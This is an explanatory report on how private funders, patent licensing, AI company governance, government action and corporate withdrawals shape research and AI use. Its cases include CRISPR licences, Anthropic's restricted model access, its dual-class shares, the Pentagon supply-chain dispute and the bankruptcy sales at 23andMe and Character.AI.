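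Private funders can also shape the public research agenda. In 2011 the Kavli Foundation, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up, organised a meeting on neuroscience and nanoscience. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* credits that meeting and the work that followed with starting the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme that the federal government helps to fund. The three organisations thus helped direct far more money than they could have spent themselves, although Congress had to approve the federal share.

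### Who answers for the choice?

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that a large foundation exercises power without the usual checks. A company that misjudges what people want loses customers, and a politician who does so can lose an election, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. Its grantees are unlikely to complain because they hope for another grant. The public also pays part of the cost. An American in the top tax bracket who gives $100 to a foundation typically saves about $35 in income tax, and other taxpayers have no say in how the foundation spends the money.

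Defenders of private funding reply that public funding is too cautious. Researchers spend 10% to 40% of their time on grant proposals, according to Route Fifty's *Silicon Valley’s New Obsession* (2022), and the process pushes them towards projects that will please a review board. Conn argues that small, quick grants let people try out ideas long before those ideas could pass peer review. Reich partly agrees. He thinks foundations are well suited to long experiments that neither companies nor governments facing elections would pay for.

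Some good evidence supports the defenders of private funding. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared NIH-funded scientists with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives long grants and tolerates early failure. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to move into new subjects.

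But the Hughes institute chooses people and lets them decide what to study. Biohub and the OpenAI Foundation start from a subject, so the study is better evidence for their patience than for their choice of topics. Conn's argument also relies on having varied funders, so that one funder's wrong guess matters less. This works less well if several funders who made their money in the same industry back the same idea. Biohub and the OpenAI Foundation are both betting that the main thing biology lacks is data for training AI models.

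In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants from the Foundation and reasonably argued that some valuable datasets are never created because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will produce open data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules and run blind contests between models that try to predict it. Anyone will be able to use the data, including OpenAI's competitors. But OpenAI sells models to drugmakers, so it also gains when the data that make such models useful become free. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the benefit to the public or the benefit to OpenAI decided the grant.

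The conflict of interest is sharper in AI safety. The Foundation's resilience programme will pay for independent testing of AI models. The programme's head, Wojciech Zaremba, is a co-founder of OpenAI, and most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in the company. A tester who found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model could therefore reduce the value of the Foundation's assets. The Foundation may well resist that pressure, but a funder with no shares in OpenAI wouldn't face it.

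### CRISPR and surrogate licensing

Patent licences affect who may turn scientific findings into medicines more than they affect what scientists study. The best-known example is CRISPR, which uses a guide molecule to lead a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA so that researchers can disable or change a gene.

Universities usually have an office that licenses their inventions, one use at a time, to companies that seem suitable. *CRISPR, Surrogate Licensing, and Scientific Discovery* (Contreras and Sherkow, 2017) describes a different arrangement, in which the CRISPR patent holders each gave a linked company exclusive rights over a very wide field, including the right to grant licences to others. That company, called the surrogate, then did the university's licensing job.

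| Inventor | Who gave the licence | Company with rights in human therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Doudna | University of California | Intellia, through Caribou Biosciences |
| Emmanuelle Charpentier | Charpentier personally | CRISPR Therapeutics |
| Feng Zhang | Broad Institute | Editas Medicine |

Each inventor had co-founded the company in question. Sherkow and Contreras (2018) point out in *Intellectual Property, Surrogate Licensing, and Precision Medicine* that this creates a tension, because universities are supposed to produce and share knowledge while the surrogates are supposed to make money from it. A surrogate may also want to develop a treatment itself, which gives it a reason to refuse a licence to a better-prepared rival.

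The usual defence of exclusive rights is that nobody will pay for clinical trials if a competitor can copy the result. That justifies an exclusive licence for one gene or one disease, but not for all of human therapy, because people have about 20,000 genes and a young company can work on perhaps a handful. KFF Health News' *Exclusive CRISPR Licenses ‘Bottleneck’ Innovation, Legal Experts Argue* quotes Contreras as saying the licences had handed an industry to "companies that will never be able to fully exploit it". Stanford had earlier licensed the basic patents on combining DNA from different organisms to more than 400 companies, none exclusively, and still earned about $255 million.

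Academic research suffered less, because universities could use CRISPR without paying and the non-profit Addgene sent out the materials. The Broad's policy also let other companies ask, after an initial period, for the rights to genes that Editas was not pursuing. Contreras wanted a general rule instead, and in Popular Science's *Who should be allowed to use CRISPR?* he called on the NIH to revise its 1999 policy so that universities would have to license broad research platforms non-exclusively.

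The first real test came in 2023, when British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease from Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics. Vertex had Charpentier's rights through its partner but not the Broad's, so it bought a non-exclusive licence from Editas. It paid $50 million upfront and agreed to annual fees of $10–40 million until 2034, plus a possible further payment. Casgevy costs about $2.2 million per patient in the United States, so the upfront payment equals the price of treating about 23 people. The Broad's patents made the drug more expensive to sell but didn't block it. A company with less money and a treatment for a very rare disease might have given up.

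Editas did worse with its own products. In late 2024 it failed to find a partner for its sickle cell treatment, stopped developing it and laid off about 65% of its staff. That fits Contreras's prediction, although many biotechnology companies without such broad rights failed in the same period. The dispute over who invented the use of CRISPR in human cells continued, and in May 2025 an American appeals court ordered the patent office to reconsider its ruling for the Broad.

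Companies now have more ways round the original patents, which start to expire around 2033. In 2024 Profluent, a Californian startup, released an AI-designed gene editor that others may use commercially without charge. But Harvard and the Broad have taken much the same approach as before to licensing newer methods, which rewrite DNA without cutting both strands. Beam Therapeutics and Prime Medicine received exclusive rights in human therapy, and David Liu, whose laboratory invented the methods, co-founded both companies.

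## Who decides what frontier AI is used for, and who can overrule them?

A developer that keeps its model on servers it controls can stop someone using it by closing their account, whereas a patent holder has to go to court to stop someone using an invention without permission. Marciniak calls such decisions private governance when they matter to society and the people affected can't easily negotiate them. A company's terms of service may determine which research a customer can do, how long the company keeps the data and when it will suspend an account.

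Marciniak doesn't regard size as wrong in itself. The risk to people's rights is greatest when four conditions coincide:

- the service is important for taking part in economic or social life;
- the provider is hard to replace;
- the provider makes its decisions opaquely;
- no effective review is available.

A decision that meets all four can still be legal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions and member states, so a customer turned away by a private company usually has no direct claim under it.

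### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic did not put it on general sale, saying that attackers could use the model as easily as defenders. It instead gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to about a dozen named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

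Suppose a volunteer maintains a small program that millions of computers run, but is not on Anthropic's list for vetted access. The service is important, though more to the program's users than to the volunteer. Anthropic was hard to replace only for a time, because OpenAI has its own vetted-access programme for security work and open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six or seven months. That delay could still be too long if an attacker found a flaw in the program first.

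The decision was partly opaque. Anthropic explained why it was restricting the model and named its main partners, but outsiders couldn't see how it chose among everyone else. The fourth condition is the clearest, because the volunteer could ask Anthropic to reconsider but couldn't appeal to any outside body.

So the release met one condition fully and the others in part. A biologist whom Anthropic turns down for its programme that loosens restrictions for trusted institutions is in a similar position, and may suffer more, because the blocked questions could be part of the laboratory's daily work. Marciniak recommends that anyone materially affected by an AI-supported decision should have a named human decision-maker, reasons they can understand and a way to appeal. Access decisions could follow the same rule. A panel could tell the volunteer why the application failed without revealing anything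 useful to an attacker.

### Who has the last word at Anthropic?

Without outside review, whoever controls the company makes the final decision. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. The offering closed on November 20, after the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The buyers paid about $93.5 billion but got very little say. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of shares.

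| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, co-founders | Together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
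| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg also reports that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own roughly 10% of Anthropic but control more than half of the general vote. If they give away 80% of their holdings, as they have pledged, they will own about 2%, but the F share will still carry 50.1% of that vote.

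Four founders who agree can decide how to cast that share's votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The trust is supposed to balance the founders and investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent, with no financial interest in the company. In October the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the security expert Richard Fontaine; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Trustees elect their own successors.

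The trust's public record so far consists mainly of choosing directors, which it has done slowly. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it planned for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of Novartis joined, according to Anthropic's announcement.

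The trust's majority lasted only weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that another of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the seat was still vacant on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties. The trust was created to check management, yet it left management with this tie-breaking vote for at least four months. The vacancy may not have changed any decision, because trust-appointed directors don't have to vote together.

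Even with a full set of directors, the trustees couldn't reverse a decision about who may use Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, though they can replace the directors who oversee the people making such decisions. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as their special share exists.

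Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also supply its computing power, so they can influence it without a vote. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake can't exceed 12% and that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets.

### OpenAI and the founder-controlled companies

The OpenAI Foundation formally has final authority over OpenAI, since it appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. In November 2023, an earlier version of the foundation's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they depended on the employees and on Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud provider,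 who wanted Altman.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. They obtained conditions that let a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation stop the release of a model, a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. However, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board at the time, so they would largely be checking themselves.

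The other large American developers have no comparable body. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of the shares. Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly voted by large margins for equal voting rights and lost. Elon Musk held about 42% of SpaceX and 79% of the votes, according to a regulatory filing from before its share offering.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns DeepMind outright. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure that would make the laboratory more independent, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

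Google's weapons policy shows how much the uses of AI can depend on people inside a company. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and it needed no regulator's permission either time.

Investors could refuse to buy shares with so few rights, but they have had little reason to. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, American technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are probably best placed to insist on keeping control, so the figures don't prove that founder control improves performance.

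### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's attempt to set terms for the US military was risky, which suggests that companies do not outrank governments. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions.

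On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both gave these orders in social media posts that cited no legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

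The government's order went well beyond ending a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it as banning defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all defence contractors, so the ban, taken literally, could have shut Claude down.

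The government sent Anthropic two letters invoking two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
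| First ruling | Blocked the government in late March | Refused to suspend the label in April |
| Main ruling | Set the designation aside on August 27 | Upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin described the government's record as "slim". Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that free speech was the central issue, because the government had acted in response to Anthropic's public comments about safe uses of Claude. The appeals court was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, MeriTalk reports. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility,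 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The rulings conflict less than they seem, since they concern different statutes. The appeals ruling leaves in place a ban on contractors using Claude in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

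Both sides have a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Elected governments answer for what their armed forces do, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working throughout an operation.

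Anthropic objects in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Thayer's argument justifies buying from another company, and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but not stopping a contractor from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The military's need for reliable tools gave it no obvious reason to punish Anthropic in unrelated markets.

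### Do companies outrank governments?

The dispute is strong evidence against the simple version of this claim. A president and a cabinet secretary used two posts to threaten Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies. The courts that protected Anthropic are also part of the state.

The government could refuse to buy Claude and stop contractors using it, but it didn't get everything it wanted, and seven months later Anthropic was still fighting in court. Before the designation, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. Whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model or remove restrictions is untested.

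The label did not cripple Anthropic's business either. Mowshowitz reports that the company's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, when the label was in force. But the California court had blocked the wider ban since March, so those figures don't show how the company would have coped if Amazon and Google had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. AI companies may well know more about their models than any government does, and they can hire more of the people who understand them. But the United States has authoritative and physical power that Anthropic lacks, because it can make binding rules and use force.

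Most governments are in a weaker position than Washington because they have no frontier lab or advanced chip factory under their jurisdiction. Marciniak warns that a state can keep formal authority over a health service or police force and still lack the technical capacity to check the AI those institutions use. A small country can ban Claude but would have trouble getting Anthropic to change it.

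### What governments can require

The federal government's main agreement with the AI industry is voluntary. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what they are supposed to check.

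A voluntary accord is not legally binding, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. The companies also have reason to comply because all six deal with an administration that tried to cut a supplier off from its business partners seven months before the signing.

State laws are binding but require less. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newest ones.

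| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Broadly similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

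These laws mainly require disclosure. None lets a state official refuse permission for a release. The bill New York's legislature originally passed banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out the ban.

California's law can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, even if no law required it to make the promise it broke. This allows some of the outside review that private governance usually lacks, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

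The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of officials' trust probably matter more than the fines. Penalties under the EU's AI Act are much larger. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's current rate. It can also require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

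In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

### Would Amodei's rules protect the public or Anthropic?

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

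Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. For example, a taxi company may willingly pay for a licence if the city stops issuing new ones.

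Amodei has an interest in the outcome. As Mowshowitz reads the share filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A sceptic can see this as an attempt to restrict competitors, but a lab that sincerely feared an unsafe race would take the same position, because if it slowed down alone it would lose customers and the race would continue. Anthropic's motives can't settle the argument, so it makes more sense to judge each rule by its likely effect.

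Risk assessments and outside tests have a large fixed cost. If they cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 2% of it, while Anthropic would pay about 0.015% at its current revenue rate. This cost is a barrier for smaller developers unless the law exempts them, as New York's does for those with annual revenue below $500 million. Revenue is an imperfect threshold because a well-funded startup could train a dangerous model before selling anything. A threshold based on training computation would cover that startup.

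If only a few laboratories were qualified to test frontier models, the same testing rule could also make newcomers wait longer than large developers, which could book the laboratories months ahead, much as they now reserve chips. Public testers that served developers on a first-come, first-served basis could prevent this. Requiring embedded evaluators is less of a problem for competition, because the requirement would make sense only for the few companies doing the most advanced work.

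Giving officials the power to block training is the proposal most likely to entrench incumbents. They would have to judge whether a company can handle a model that nobody has built yet, and a lab with a long safety record and staff they already know could persuade them more easily. An administration could also abuse this power to punish a particular company. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon is a good reason for published criteria, short deadlines and quick appeals to a court.

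The waiting period could have the opposite effect. A 90-day wait would be about as long as the best open-weight model's recent lag behind closed ones. If only the leaders had to wait, followers could catch up during that time. The lead might shrink by less than 90 days, though, because the leaders could keep doing other research. If every lab had to wait at the same stage, the gaps would stay roughly the same. Chinese developers would gain most if the rule covered only American ones.

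Sacks's charge applies much more to some parts of the plan than to others. Exempting small developers and allowing independent appeals would remove much of the unfairness while keeping the safety rules. Companies that oppose regulation also gain if they avoid it, so self-interest is no reason to dismiss only one side.

### Election spending

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of this argument in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over separate state laws, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

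Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI apparently didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. With such a large national swing, a group's success may have depended more on which party's candidates it backed than on its advertising.

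Campaign spending can matter even when it fails to win seats, because a legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may drop a bill before a vote. Election results don't capture that effect. One of the largest AI companies also funded the other side, so the results don't show that voters defeated the AI companies.

Transformer thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. The kind of bill Amodei wants would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

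## What happens to people who depend on a company that changes course?

The new laws on frontier AI cover the release of models much more than their withdrawal. A company may drop a product because it has run out of money, found a better use for its staff or sold the business. Its users rarely have a say, and the consequences for them vary greatly.

| Case | What changed | Who decided | Substitutes | Users' remedy |
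|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2026 | Google DeepMind dispersed the team | DeepMind's management | Free database, several similar models | Little need for one so far |
| Argus II eye implant, 2019–20 | Maker ended production and most support | Second Sight's management, short of money | None that fitted the implant | Second-hand parts |
| NeuroVista brain implant, 2013 | Maker closed, and participants lost their implants | The company, after its funding ran out | None | None |
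| 23andMe, 2025 | Customers' DNA data got a new owner | The company, with a court's approval | Other DNA tests | Deleting the data |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Chatbots and chat histories went up for sale | The company, subject to a court's approval | Many other chatbots | Objections by state attorneys general |
| Copenhagen biologists, 2026 | Their AI supplier began research in their field | Anthropic | Rival and open-weight models | Leaving Claude |

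### AlphaFold without its team

In late July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had disbanded its AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had already announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of research, as saying that the laboratory had spent nine years on "grand challenges" but that "the strategy has evolved".

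Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports calm reactions from two leading scientists. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded the blind contest that AlphaFold 2 dominated in 2020, thought DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do and was looking for its next mission.

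Two people are a small sample, but the facts support them. The researchers who use AlphaFold mostly need its predictions, which are still available after the team's departure. The AlphaFold Database covers more than 200 million proteins and has had over three million users, according to EMBL, the European laboratory whose bioinformatics institute runs it with DeepMind. The two recently renewed their partnership. EMBL-EBI's *New AlphaFold Database entry pages* gives the licence as CC-BY 4.0, so anyone can copy and reuse the data, and the owner can't revoke the licence for people who already have a copy. The database is still growing. In March 2026 the partners, with Nvidia and Seoul National University, began adding predictions for protein complexes, as the University of Leeds' *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) reports. For new predictions, DeepMind's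 server remains open, and outside groups have their own versions of AlphaFold 3.

Moult still lists many unsolved problems. Many proteins work as parts of larger complexes and switch between several shapes, and scientists struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind. Whoever solves these problems may not share the solution. Isomorphic has kept its newest system secret, and Scientific American reports that Demis Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little revenue. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August. So AlphaFold's existing users lost nothing in the break-up, but they have less reason to expect another free release like it.

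### Implants that outlive their makers' interest

The Argus II gave a crude form of vision to people blind from retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited retinal disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor on the user's belt, which controlled 60 electrodes inside the eye. More than 350 people received the device, which cost about $150,000 excluding surgery. Second Sight, the manufacturer, stopped production in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, then laid off most of its staff in March 2020 when it nearly ran out of money.

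Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, who investigated the case for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022, found that people could keep using their implants until something broke. A Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, damaged his processor in late 2020 and had to look for second-hand parts because the company no longer did repairs. Someone whose implant failed could leave it in the eye, where it might complicate an MRI scan, or have another operation to remove it.

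In the NeuroVista trial, participants lost devices that still worked. Fifteen people in Melbourne with severe epilepsy received electrodes on the surface of the brain and a handheld unit designed to warn them when a seizure was likely. The predictions were good enough for researchers to switch on the warnings for ten participants. One participant, Rita Leggett, came to regard the device as part of herself. After NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, the participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy hers, but they were unsuccessful, and she was the last participant to give up the device.

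In 2023, the ethicists Frederic Gilbert and Marcello Ienca and the neurologist Mark Cook, who led the trial, argued that removing such a device against a person's wishes may violate that person's human rights. But a bankrupt company can't maintain an implant, and without maintenance the implant can become infected or fail. The trial found no significant improvement in participants' clinical condition after four months, so Leggett's experience may not have been typical. Her case is a stronger argument for a duty to arrange maintenance funding before a trial starts than for a right to keep any experimental implant.

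The outcome of later cases depended on who was willing to take over. When Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, closed in 2019, it left more than 700 people with an implant that doctors could adjust only with the company's software. Liam Drew reported in *Nature* in 2022 that one of them, a German electrical engineer called Markus Möllmann-Bohle, had kept his working by repairing it himself. The French company Pixium Vision also became insolvent. No law guaranteed a buyer for its retinal chip, PRIMA, but Science Corporation bought it in 2024. A trial with 38 participants continued, and good results were published the following year.

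Users can lose support even when the maker stays in business. In 2024 a small electrical fault disabled the robotic exoskeleton that Michael Straight, a paralysed former jockey, had used for about ten years. The manufacturer, Lifeward, at first refused to fix it because it was more than five years old. The company agreed to the repair after the story attracted publicity, which most patients can't count on.

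### DNA and private chats in bankruptcy

A 23andMe customer could easily find another DNA test, but the company still had the results from the first. People can't change their genome as they would a password, and a genome also reveals something about relatives who never signed up.

Regeneron won the first auction for 23andMe's assets in May 2025 with a bid of $256 million. Bidding then reopened, and Anne Wojcicki's non-profit, TTAM, offered nearly $50 million more and accepted new limits on how it could use the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia had sued to stop any sale without each customer's express consent. The judge appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks and approved the sale in June without requiring new consent. TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy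 policy, email customers before the sale closed and let them delete their data at any time. About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, had already asked for deletion, and the data of customers who never asked went to TTAM.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its records cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that these records include conversations with "therapist" bots about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, as well as risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged.

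The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash, and Hong found nothing in the agreement restricting what the company could do with the chats after the sale. The contract depended on a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). An earlier draft contract for bidders had left out all nine privacy conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

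Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court had ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the judge also made Character.AI name the investment firm behind the bidder, Octave Advisors. Forty-two attorneys general argued that state law forbids selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those from when users were minors. They asked the court to at least exclude such data from any deal.

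Smirks and Pangs won the auction on changed terms. The winning bid was over $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. The buyer gets the brand, apps, AI models and adult users' accounts, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Disney is paying $20 million for some legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

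Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and argues that chats have to move with the platform so that users can keep their characters and histories. That is a fair point, since deleting everything would protect users' privacy but take away what many of them value. But adults should be able to choose deletion before the transfer. The cash offer more than doubled even though the sale no longer included minors' accounts, so it is hard to argue that protecting minors had made the platform unsellable.

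### A supplier that became a rival

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data and found a long array of regular repeats beside the gene for a known enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART. In the laboratory, infected bacteria copied the array into short RNA molecules, but nobody yet knows what ART does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

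Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying these systems for four years and using Claude in his research for three. His private account held unpublished analyses and drafts of his dissertation. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work and says he can't show that it did. He raised the possibility that his chats had helped to train Claude, but thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, gives Anthropic's reply that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on users' input, and that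 the molecular biology team has no access to such records.

Both accounts could be true, because sequence databases are public and two groups looking for oddities near the same family of enzymes could easily find the same pattern. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could prove that Mestre's team saw it first, but they wouldn't show whether any information passed from the chats to the agents. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial. Its consumer terms have allowed training on chats since 2025 if the user's settings permit it, so a researcher has to trust both the settings and the company's internal barriers.

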